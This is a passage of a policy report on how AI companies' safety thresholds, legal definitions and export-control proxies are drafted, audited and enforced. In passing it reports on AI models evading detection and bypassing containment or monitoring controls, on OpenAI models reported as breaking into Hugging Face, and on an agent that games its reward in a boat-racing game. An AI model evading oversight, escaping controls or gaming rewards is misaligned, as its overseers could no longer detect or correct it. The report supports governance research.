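Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The company divides each risk into tiers, which must be measurable and based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the company commits itself before the model reaches it.

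A signatory must also explain how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory must take further measures before going ahead. The AI Office receives the full framework, while the public may see only a summary.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the company's SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework for the EU code. It sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The AI Office may have seen a more complete version of the EU framework.

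Some of the tiers are hard to measure. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control partly by being able to "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". An ordinary evaluation might not reveal that ability. Testers could instead tell the model to hide a flaw in some software and count how often reviewers find it. That would measure whether the model can hide things when asked, though the model might still conceal the ability from the testers.

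The framework gives no figure for acceptable risk. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold through "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It also treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompts may reveal more capability. This is scientifically sensible, but two examiners with the same test results could still disagree about the model's tier.

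OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes risks of more than 50 "fatalities", whereas SB 53 counts people who are killed or seriously injured. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the statutory threshold but not OpenAI's figure. The difference may not matter, since OpenAI's list of covered risks isn't exhaustive and its introduction refers to the statutory definition. But an examiner who relied only on the company's summary could miss such a case.

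### Which words an outsider could check

Companies describe similar dangers in different words. The table compares thresholds from OpenAI's April 2025 policy, Anthropic's May 2025 policy and Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and OpenAI is rewriting its own.

| Threshold, in summary | What an outsider could check | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
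| **OpenAI, biology (High):** gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Results of trials with novices who have only 2021 tools or also the model | "Meaningful" |
| **OpenAI, cyber (High):** removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations by automating attacks or the discovery and use of software flaws | Whether the model completes an attack without help | "Reasonably hardened" targets; "operationally relevant" flaws |
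| **OpenAI, self-improvement (Critical):** produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Release dates | What counts as a generation |
| **Anthropic, weapons:** significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain and use weapons of mass destruction | Results of trials with science graduates | "Significantly" |
| **Anthropic, AI research:** fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company | Very little without access to the company | "Fully"; what that researcher's work includes |
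| **Google DeepMind, cyber:** gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Very little | "Enough"; "expected"; "severe" |

The OpenAI thresholds come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the company used before writing a separate document for the regulators. Even the threshold expressed as a fraction depends on unstated choices. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to its o3 model as an example of a generation. It released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, announced o3 on 20 December and released o3 on 16 April 2025. If the generation ended with the announcement, it took about 14 weeks, and a fifth of that is less than three weeks. If it ended with the release, it took about 31 weeks, and a fifth is just over six. OpenAI's own example of the faster pace, four weeks, falls between the two.

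Google DeepMind's wording for its cyber threshold became harder to check between versions. In February 2025 the threshold referred to cutting the cost or resources of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Outsiders could have estimated that reduction by having professional hackers attempt the same tasks with and without the model. The later wording refers to expected harm, which fits the purpose better because it is what people care about, but no one can measure it directly.

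When OpenAI published its cyber threshold, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High level vague. It pointed out that a model might greatly help human hackers before it automated their work. Such a model would be dangerous without clearly meeting the threshold.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first release that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not putting in place the safeguards that its own framework required at that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the complaint and OpenAI's reply that it was confident it had complied.

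The dispute concerns one row of a table in the *Preparedness Framework*. One column describes two risks from a model with High cyber capability. The model could automate cyberattacks and increase their number. It could also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction), bypass the controls that OpenAI uses to contain and monitor its models.

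The next column lists the required safeguards. One item requires High-standard safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) for "large-scale internal deployment". That item doesn't mention autonomy.

The Midas Project took the list as written to mean that a High cyber rating alone requires the safeguards. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

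The Midas Project has the better reading. A condition in the description of a risk doesn't normally limit a separate list of requirements, and OpenAI could easily have repeated it there. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both found the passage clear. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since misalignment safeguards address the second risk, which does mention autonomy.

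The entry for long-range autonomy in a second table of the framework could support either side. It requires a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in *any* tracked category. Taken literally, that requirement doesn't depend on how autonomous the model is. But because it appears in the autonomy row, OpenAI could say it covers only autonomous models.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, an examiner would have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits in its safety report that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line work. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the result. But OpenAI also wrote in the report that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber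 tasks after tens of hours.

OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties differently. It could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High. It had no good way to measure autonomy, but concluded that the model lacked that ability. Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, argued that a company that can't rule out a dangerous level of autonomy should assume that the model has it. This is a strong argument for caution, but a weaker argument that OpenAI breached its framework, unless the framework itself requires OpenAI to resolve uncertainty that way.

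If the safeguards were required, OpenAI probably didn't have them. It had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but it reviewed the models' actions only after they happened. The safety report concedes that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

An examiner would need several more facts before finding a violation of SB 53:

- **Was it a frontier model?** The framework duty covers no others.
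- **Was internal use "large-scale", and when?** The disputed safeguard concerns use inside OpenAI, not the public release, and SB 53 took effect only in January 2026.
- **Which document was binding?** The complaint assumed that the *Preparedness Framework* was OpenAI's legal framework at the time.

If OpenAI's explanation of its wording changed what the framework required, OpenAI had made a material modification and had 30 days to publish a new version with a justification. Otherwise, OpenAI still had to follow the original wording. It promised to clarify its meaning in future versions, but that doesn't settle what the existing version required in February.

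The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Mowshowitz said that a developer wouldn't delay a release by even a day to avoid SB 53's fines. A public finding that OpenAI had broken the law would probably matter more to the company than a fine.

### A second framework with fewer promises

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as its SB 53 framework. OpenAI still uses the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had already published an SB 53 compliance framework in December 2025, separate from its voluntary safety policy.

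OpenAI's legal document keeps most of the old capability descriptions but leaves out some of the measures tied to them. The second cyber tier closely follows the old High threshold, and the third repeats the Critical one almost word for word. The older table has a column listing the safeguards required at each threshold. The newer tables give examples of what a model at each tier can do, and OpenAI promises in a separate section to take "appropriate" measures that reduce risk to "acceptable levels". The document doesn't attach the disputed safeguard against misalignment to the second tier or the promise to halt development to the third.

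OpenAI has good reasons for having two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A legal framework has to cover much smaller disasters, and OpenAI may want to experiment with stricter practices than the law requires. But the split leaves the more specific promises in the document that is harder to enforce. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still cover those promises, although a company that made a promise in good faith and later changed its mind would have a strong defence.

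### When a model becomes "Critical"

The older framework was tested again in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

1. With tools, it can find and develop working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, critical systems, without human help.
2. It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

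At that level, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that several safety experts thought the models had met the threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that, on a plain reading, they had, but noted that the attacks might not have covered "all severity levels".

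The severity wording would matter only for the first route. Under the second, an examiner would ask whether the agents' strategy was new, whether Hugging Face was well protected and how specific the agents' instructions were. The hack is decent evidence on all three questions, but the wording of each criterion leaves room for argument. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical.

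OpenAI did apply the term to a later model, Astra. On 7 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Some Astra training continued under stricter security. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI found that the model met the threshold.

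Nobody outside OpenAI had the model, the test results and the staff to reach that finding so quickly. The company also accepted burdens, including extra monitoring that used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covered. Thresholds that a company writes for itself can evidently affect what it does.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. The promise lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which could happen well before it installs them. An examiner would need to know when OpenAI specified those safeguards, and would have to decide whether a model that only might be Critical triggered the promise. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

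### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's dispute concerns its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, meaning that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The threshold applies if the speed-up has been observed or is only expected.

On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

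Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

METR and Anthropic agree that progress is accelerating but rely on different evidence. Both could be right, because models can improve quickly on tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring while improving more slowly at choosing research questions. To decide whether anyone has *observed* the speed-up, an examiner has to choose a measure of progress and a past period for comparison, then separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff. If a lab doubles its computing power and its progress also doubles, AI assistance may have contributed little.

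The word "expected" makes some of these measurements unnecessary. It also lets the company prepare before a speed-up outpaces its safety staff. But expectations can differ more than measurements do. Suppose three of the company's researchers give a 30%, 50% and 80% chance that the speed-up will happen within a year. Whether the company "expects" it depends on whose forecast counts, how likely the speed-up has to be and how far ahead the researchers must look.

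In this case the broad wording led the company to declare the threshold met, perhaps earlier than it would have under a test based only on observation. The same wording could let another company wait, since outsiders can rarely prove what a company expected. A drafter could require the company to record a dated probability forecast every three months and treat the threshold as met when the forecast exceeds a stated figure. An examiner could then check the records, but not whether the forecasts were honest.

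Outsiders also can't fully repeat METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That concern may be legitimate, but readers have to trust METR's judgment about the redacted evidence. Whether a state could enforce the threshold depends on whether the threshold also appears in Anthropic's SB 53 framework.

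### Self-classification under New York City's hiring law

Frontier AI frameworks are too new to show how self-classification works across many companies. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, provides some evidence from another field. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates.

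The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's rules narrow those words to three situations:

- The employer relies only on the tool's output.
- The output counts for more than any other single factor.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a human decision.

The second test depends on weights that many managers never assign. The law applies if the tool's score counts for 40% of a decision, the interview for 35% and references for 25%. If the score counts for 35% and the interview for 40%, the law doesn't apply unless the employer also uses the score to overrule people. An employer can say that its managers give the interview more weight, and a city official may have no record that proves otherwise.

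*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers without a published audit had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have decided that their tool didn't "substantially assist" anyone. An employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to publish anything, so outsiders can't distinguish a lawful exemption from a violation.

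The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit gives more direct evidence about examiners. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The auditors may have looked harder, but the difference is still large for two public bodies applying the same law. The city had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, perhaps because applicants seldom know how an employer reached its decision.

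The comparison with frontier AI is limited because Local Law 144 covers a huge number of employers, with fines that start at no more than $500, while frontier AI has a few well-known laboratories that journalists, researchers and former staff watch. Those observers can use public documents, as the Midas Project did, but they can't see whether a company decided internally that a model fell just below a threshold. The example of the hiring law suggests that a company that classifies itself as exempt should have to file a short explanation for an examiner to check.

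### What Illinois auditors will judge

Illinois will require independent auditors from 2028, and they must decide what counts as substantial compliance. They will have much better access to evidence than the Midas Project did, but they will still have to interpret the company's wording.

"Substantial" compliance allows for minor failures. American contract law has a similar idea. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (New York, 1921), a builder had installed pipe from a different manufacturer than the contract specified. The pipe was just as good, and the court held that the owner still had to pay because the failure was trivial and innocent. Courts look at the purpose of a promise and how much the failure matters, which is more useful than counting how many promises were kept.

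Suppose a developer's framework contains 40 commitments, and an auditor finds that the developer kept 39. If the broken commitment was a deadline for a routine report, missed by two days, most auditors would probably find substantial compliance. But if the developer ran a dangerous model throughout the company without the required misalignment safeguards, 39 out of 40 would be misleading. A good audit standard would therefore name the commitments whose breach always prevents a finding of substantial compliance.

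An auditor assessing GPT-5.3-Codex would first have to decide whether High cyber capability alone required the safeguards. If it didn't, the auditor would have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and then whether any missing safeguard was serious enough to matter. Even with full access to OpenAI's records and interviews with its staff, the auditor could have trouble with the first decision, because private evidence of the intended meaning may differ from what was published. Using the published meaning would be fairer to outsiders, who have nothing else to rely on.

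Auditors can also check the company's text too narrowly. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should choose their own criteria and measurements instead of only validating the methods the company selected. Otherwise a developer could pass by carefully following a weak test. But whether the framework is good and whether the company followed it are different questions, so auditors should report the two answers separately.

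Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which is about the best that AI audits now offer, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, the auditor could rule out major deception. Two Illinois auditors could both report substantial compliance after very different amounts of checking, so each report should include the level of assurance.

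The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reads vague promises strictly may lose the client to one who reads them generously. The proposal would set standard terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and AI companies, and require auditors to disclose financial ties. It also calls for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the developer.

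### Expertise and the incentive to write vaguely

Company-written thresholds have advantages, because developers know their models best and can change a test in weeks, whereas a legislature may need a year. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, supports transparency rules because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies power to verify what the companies report. It also identifies how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the choices for California.

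A company can be fined for breaking a precise promise, but almost never for breaking a promise to take "appropriate measures". Mowshowitz pointed out that enforcing the law against OpenAI would punish it for making good commitments and admitting that it had not met them. A rival with a vaguer framework could act the same way and face no complaint.

Companies still have reasons to be specific, since staff need clear instructions and customers or insurers may ask for them. OpenAI's Critical threshold was specific enough for experts to apply it to the Hugging Face hack within days. But these reasons existed before SB 53, and the law now penalizes precision without requiring it. The gap between OpenAI's two frameworks is what one would expect from that incentive, but it doesn't prove the company's motive.

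One remedy is to interpret ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with insurance policies. That rule would probably decide the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute in favour of the Midas Project, and it would encourage developers to fix unclear wording before a release. But on its own it would also encourage them to delete promises, so a law would need to set minimum content too. For each threshold, the law could require the framework to name at least one test, the result that triggers action, the action and the person responsible. The company would still choose all four, and an examiner could check whether it had followed them.

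## Keeping a definition accurate as technology and companies adapt

A definition that every examiner applies the same way can still stop serving its purpose. Technology can change until the definition covers the wrong things, or companies can redesign their products to fall just outside it. Both have happened to US export controls on computers and chips.

### How a proxy loses its purpose

The Institute for Law and AI calls this "governance misspecification". *The Governance Misspecification Problem* borrows the term from AI safety research, where a misspecified goal is one that leads a system to do something its designers didn't want. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a software agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for winning. The agent scored more by driving in tight circles to collect the same bonuses, and never finished the race. A law's text is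 like the points in this example, with winning as its purpose. The law is misspecified when its effects, as officials and courts apply it, don't serve that purpose.

A legal definition can become outdated when technology changes. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common, so it passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required royalties on digital recording equipment. But the Act's definition of a "digital musical recording" left out anything stored on a computer hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal court held that the Act didn't cover a device that copied from hard drives, though it accepted that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

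Sometimes an opponent designs around a rule's wording. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circle, so it was never technically in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on better wording in 1979.

Other definitions are wrong from the start. In 2011 Nevada defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that the definition covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace the law.

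The way to fix a definition depends on why it failed. Nevada's drafters could have caught their mistake by applying the definition to a list of cars on sale. Regular updates would have helped with MP3 players. They help less against someone determined to avoid the law, who can redesign after each update, so a law may also need to forbid the avoidance itself. For example, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits a crime even if the money was earned legally. But a prosecutor then has to prove why the customer split the deposit, which takes more evidence than proving the amount.

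*The Governance Misspecification Problem* also recommends stating a law's purpose in its text, so that courts can use it to interpret unclear words. It concedes there is little evidence on whether such clauses work. They are unlikely to help when the words are clear but wrong, as they were for hard drives.

### Supercomputer limits, 1991 to 2006

In the 1990s the US government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and restricted exports above a limit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* traces how the limit changed:

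| Year | Limit in MTOPS | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 | 6.9 times over the year |

The limit rose 436-fold in nine years, roughly doubling every year. Foreign companies were selling faster and faster computers, so an old limit cost American companies sales without keeping those computers from anyone.

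In the late 1990s, buyers became able to link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Ten machines of 6,900 MTOPS were each below the 1996 limit, but their combined theoretical speed was 69,000 MTOPS, nearly ten times the limit. Setting a different limit would not have fixed this, because the rule measured single machines and buyers could combine as many as they liked. The government kept using MTOPS until 2006, when it switched to a measure called weighted teraflops. According to the Institute, the controls were badly misspecified for nearly seven years.

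The government could change the number three times in one year, but changing the unit took far longer. AI laws could have the same problem. If an agency may only raise or lower a threshold of 10^26 training operations, it can't start counting the computing a model uses after training, even if that becomes the better indicator of danger.

### AI chip limits, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded a performance limit and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more (Covington, *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing*, 2022).

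The transfer rate was a reasonable proxy, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by changing one. Clarke reported in *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* that Chinese distributors were soon advertising Nvidia's A800, which appeared to be the banned A100 with slower links. Nvidia did the same to its newer H100 and called the result the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, so the slower links evidently didn't prevent serious AI work.

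In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer rate and added a limit on "performance density", which it designed "to preempt future workarounds". The rule uses two measures:

*Total processing performance* = trillions of operations per second × the number of bits in each number processed

*Performance density* = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

An H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance of about 15,800. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. The strictest category covers chips with a performance of at least 4,800, and chips with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. If a manufacturer split the H100's design into four smaller chips, each would have a performance of about 3,950, which is below the main limit, but its density would still be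 about 19, so it would need a licence.

The density limit stopped one obvious workaround, but a chip could still fall just under the rule's thresholds. According to Export Compliance Daily, a lower category started at a performance of 2,400, or 1,600 for denser chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of about 2,370 and a density low enough to fall outside the rule. The rule also didn't measure memory speed, which matters a great deal for running models, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all.

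The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip to stay under the export-control threshold, she would "control it the very next day". But the rule that covered the A800 took effect about a year after the chip appeared, and the H20 was on sale for more than a year before it needed a licence.

A regulator can reverse much of a definition's effect without changing the definition, by changing how it treats the items covered. BIS loosened its export policy this way in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) kept the licence requirement but ended the presumption that BIS would refuse certain exports to China. BIS now reviews applications case by case if a chip's performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.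 The MI325X has a performance of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing products. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, though none had shipped by then.

The January rule handles evidence well because the examiner doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's figures. An independent American laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves, usually by testing a sample that the laboratory chooses.

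Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting time on restricted chips in places such as Malaysia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. They could do this because the 2023 rule restricted exports of chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but didn't expressly mention renting. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give such companies "significant" computing power. "Significant" means a combined performance above 12 million, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

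The new limit adds up chips across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This addresses the weakness that clusters exposed in the 1990s. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total is about 15.8 million and the supplier needs a licence. If the sites aren't linked, neither reaches the limit. But training one large model across unlinked sites is much harder, so a company that avoids the rule this way also gives up much of what the rule is meant to deny it. Companies that switched to the A800 gave up far less. Drafters choosing a proxy should ask how much of the danger remains after a company makes the cheapest change that escapes the rule.

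BIS has also claimed that the 2023 wording always prohibited this kind of renting. That claim is hard to reconcile with its earlier guidance that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export rules, which WilmerHale quotes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. A company penalized for renting out chips in 2024 would have a good argument that it had no fair warning.

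### Ways to update a definition

BIS can move quickly partly because Congress has exempted export rules from the usual public comment procedure. Most AI safety regulators have no such exemption, and some can't change the definitions they apply at all.

| Method | Speed | Legal strength | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| European delegated act | Probably 6 to 12 months | Binding across the EU | Governments press for figures that suit their own companies |
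| California's recommendations | A year or more | None until the legislature acts, then very strong | Legislators ignore the report |
| New York rule | Several months, or at once in an emergency | Binding if it stays within the statute | The agency stretches its power |
| Guidance | Days or weeks | Doesn't bind courts | The agency reverses itself without warning |
| Automatic indexing | Immediate | Same as the law that contains it | Someone manipulates the index |
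| Expiry date | Set in advance | Full until the date, then none | Opponents block renewal |
| Outside standard | Depends on the standards body | Strong for a named edition, weaker for later ones | Companies write the standard that binds them |

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds for systemic risk by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission consults experts from the member states, normally publishes a draft for comment, and adopts the act. The European Parliament and the Council of national governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators, so it is less likely to have to rely on an obsolete unit. But the Act sets no date by which the Commission must decide whether a change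 is necessary.

**California's annual recommendations.** An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The final law replaced that power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology to the legislature. If the report due in January 2027 recommends a change, legislators could pass a bill by September, and it would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. Because the Attorney General also decides whom to sue, that office could have redefined the law to reach a particular company. The legislature could have avoided this risk and still allowed updates by regulation if it had given the power to the Department of Technology. Reports alone may achieve little, since *The Governance Misspecification Problem* finds that American agencies often treat required reviews as a formality.

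New York agencies usually publish a proposed rule and accept comments for 60 days. An emergency rule takes effect immediately but lapses after 90 days unless the agency renews it. DIGIT, the state's AI office, could by rule define "control" of an affiliate or say whether computing used to generate data counts toward the total. It probably couldn't change the thresholds of 10^26 operations or $500 million, because the legislature wrote those into the statute.

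Guidance is suitable when a rule already exists and people only need to know what it means. When the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, exporters were unsure whether older restrictions on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still applied. BIS answered with guidance on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But relying on guidance is risky because an agency can change its position, as BIS did on renting chips.

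Automatic indexing works well for dollar thresholds because government statisticians publish the index and no single company can influence it much. In 2000, Congress required companies to report mergers worth more than $50 million and tied that figure to the size of the economy. By 2025, the threshold had risen to $126.4 million without another vote. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold has no such adjustment.

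Computing power is much harder to index. Suppose the government had decided in 1991 that its supercomputer limit would double every two years, the pace that people often call Moore's law. By 2000 the limit would have been:

195 × 2^4.5 ≈ 4,400 MTOPS

The figure the government chose in 2000 was about 19 times higher. An index based on the largest AI training runs could follow developments more closely, but it would depend on totals that developers rarely publish, and a company could move the threshold with one very large run.

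An expiry date forces legislators to look at a definition again, but it can also leave a gap. Some of the USA PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers expired in March 2020 because Congress failed to agree on a renewal. A drafter can avoid this by keeping the old definition in force until a new one replaces it, though that removes much of the pressure to act. SB 1047 would have kept its old definition in this way if the state agency had missed its deadline.

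A law could define a capability as a score on a test that an outside standards body maintains. The body could then revise the test without a new law, but the people with the most relevant expertise often work for the companies the law covers. American federal agencies can adopt only a specific edition of an outside standard, so they must make a new rule each time they want to use a later one. This prevents the standards body from changing the law by itself, but it also loses much of the speed gained by relying on an outside standard.

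Letting an agency raise or lower a compute threshold seems better than any of the automatic methods. The statute could limit each change, say to a factor of three, and require the agency to publish its reasons and apply the new threshold only to later training runs.

### What American courts let federal agencies define

A federal agency that wants to change a definition normally publishes a proposal, takes comments, responds to them, and publishes the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause" if following them would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but companies can challenge that claim in court.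 Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline by statute.

The agency also needs the power to write the definition. The *Loper Bright* decision, which ended judges' deference to agencies on unclear statutes, makes this harder, as a dispute about electric motors shows. A federal energy law lets the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for a "small electric motor", but the law's definition of the term doesn't settle every case. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower wasn't small.

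In 2011 the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today the court would decide for itself which of the two readings is better. It might still agree with the department, but the department's choice would count only as far as its reasoning persuaded the judges.

The same could happen to a definition of a frontier model. Suppose a federal law covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and an agency announced that 4 × 10^25 operations were enough to match that performance by 2027. If the law hadn't expressly given the agency power to set yearly figures, a company with a model at 5 × 10^25 could ask a court to decide the number afresh, which judges are poorly placed to do. Congress can prevent this with one sentence authorising the agency to set and revise the compute figure, but that power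 might not let the agency switch to another measure.

In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a rule under which the legal term "firearm" includes some kits of parts for building a gun at home. The agency had updated its reading of the term in response to a new product, and it won without deference from the Court because the statute's words could cover at least some of the kits. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Court held that trial judges need not follow the Federal Communications Commission's view that an online fax service isn't a "telephone facsimile machine". A company could therefore follow an agency's published reading of a term and still lose a lawsuit over it.

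Two further doctrines limit how much power Congress can give an agency. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to satisfy, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it in only two cases, both in 1935. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) warned that the Court might soon make the test stricter. The Court declined to do so in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where it upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services and rejected the argument that Congress had to cap the amount raised. A law that tells an agency to set a compute threshold at the level where models begin to pose catastrophic risk would very probably satisfy the test.

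The major questions doctrine is a greater threat. It requires clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that a law allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency didn't authorise tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The doctrine shouldn't prevent an agency from adjusting a threshold under an explicit power, but it would probably prevent one from using a general consumer protection law to license frontier models.

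These doctrines apply to federal agencies, but states have their own. In 2014, New York's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the city's health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators. DIGIT would face the same objection if it used its rulemaking power to extend the RAISE Act to a new class of companies.

### The FRONTIER Act

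The main federal proposal would write much of the state laws' vocabulary into national law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but changes several other terms, according to the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026):

| Term | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
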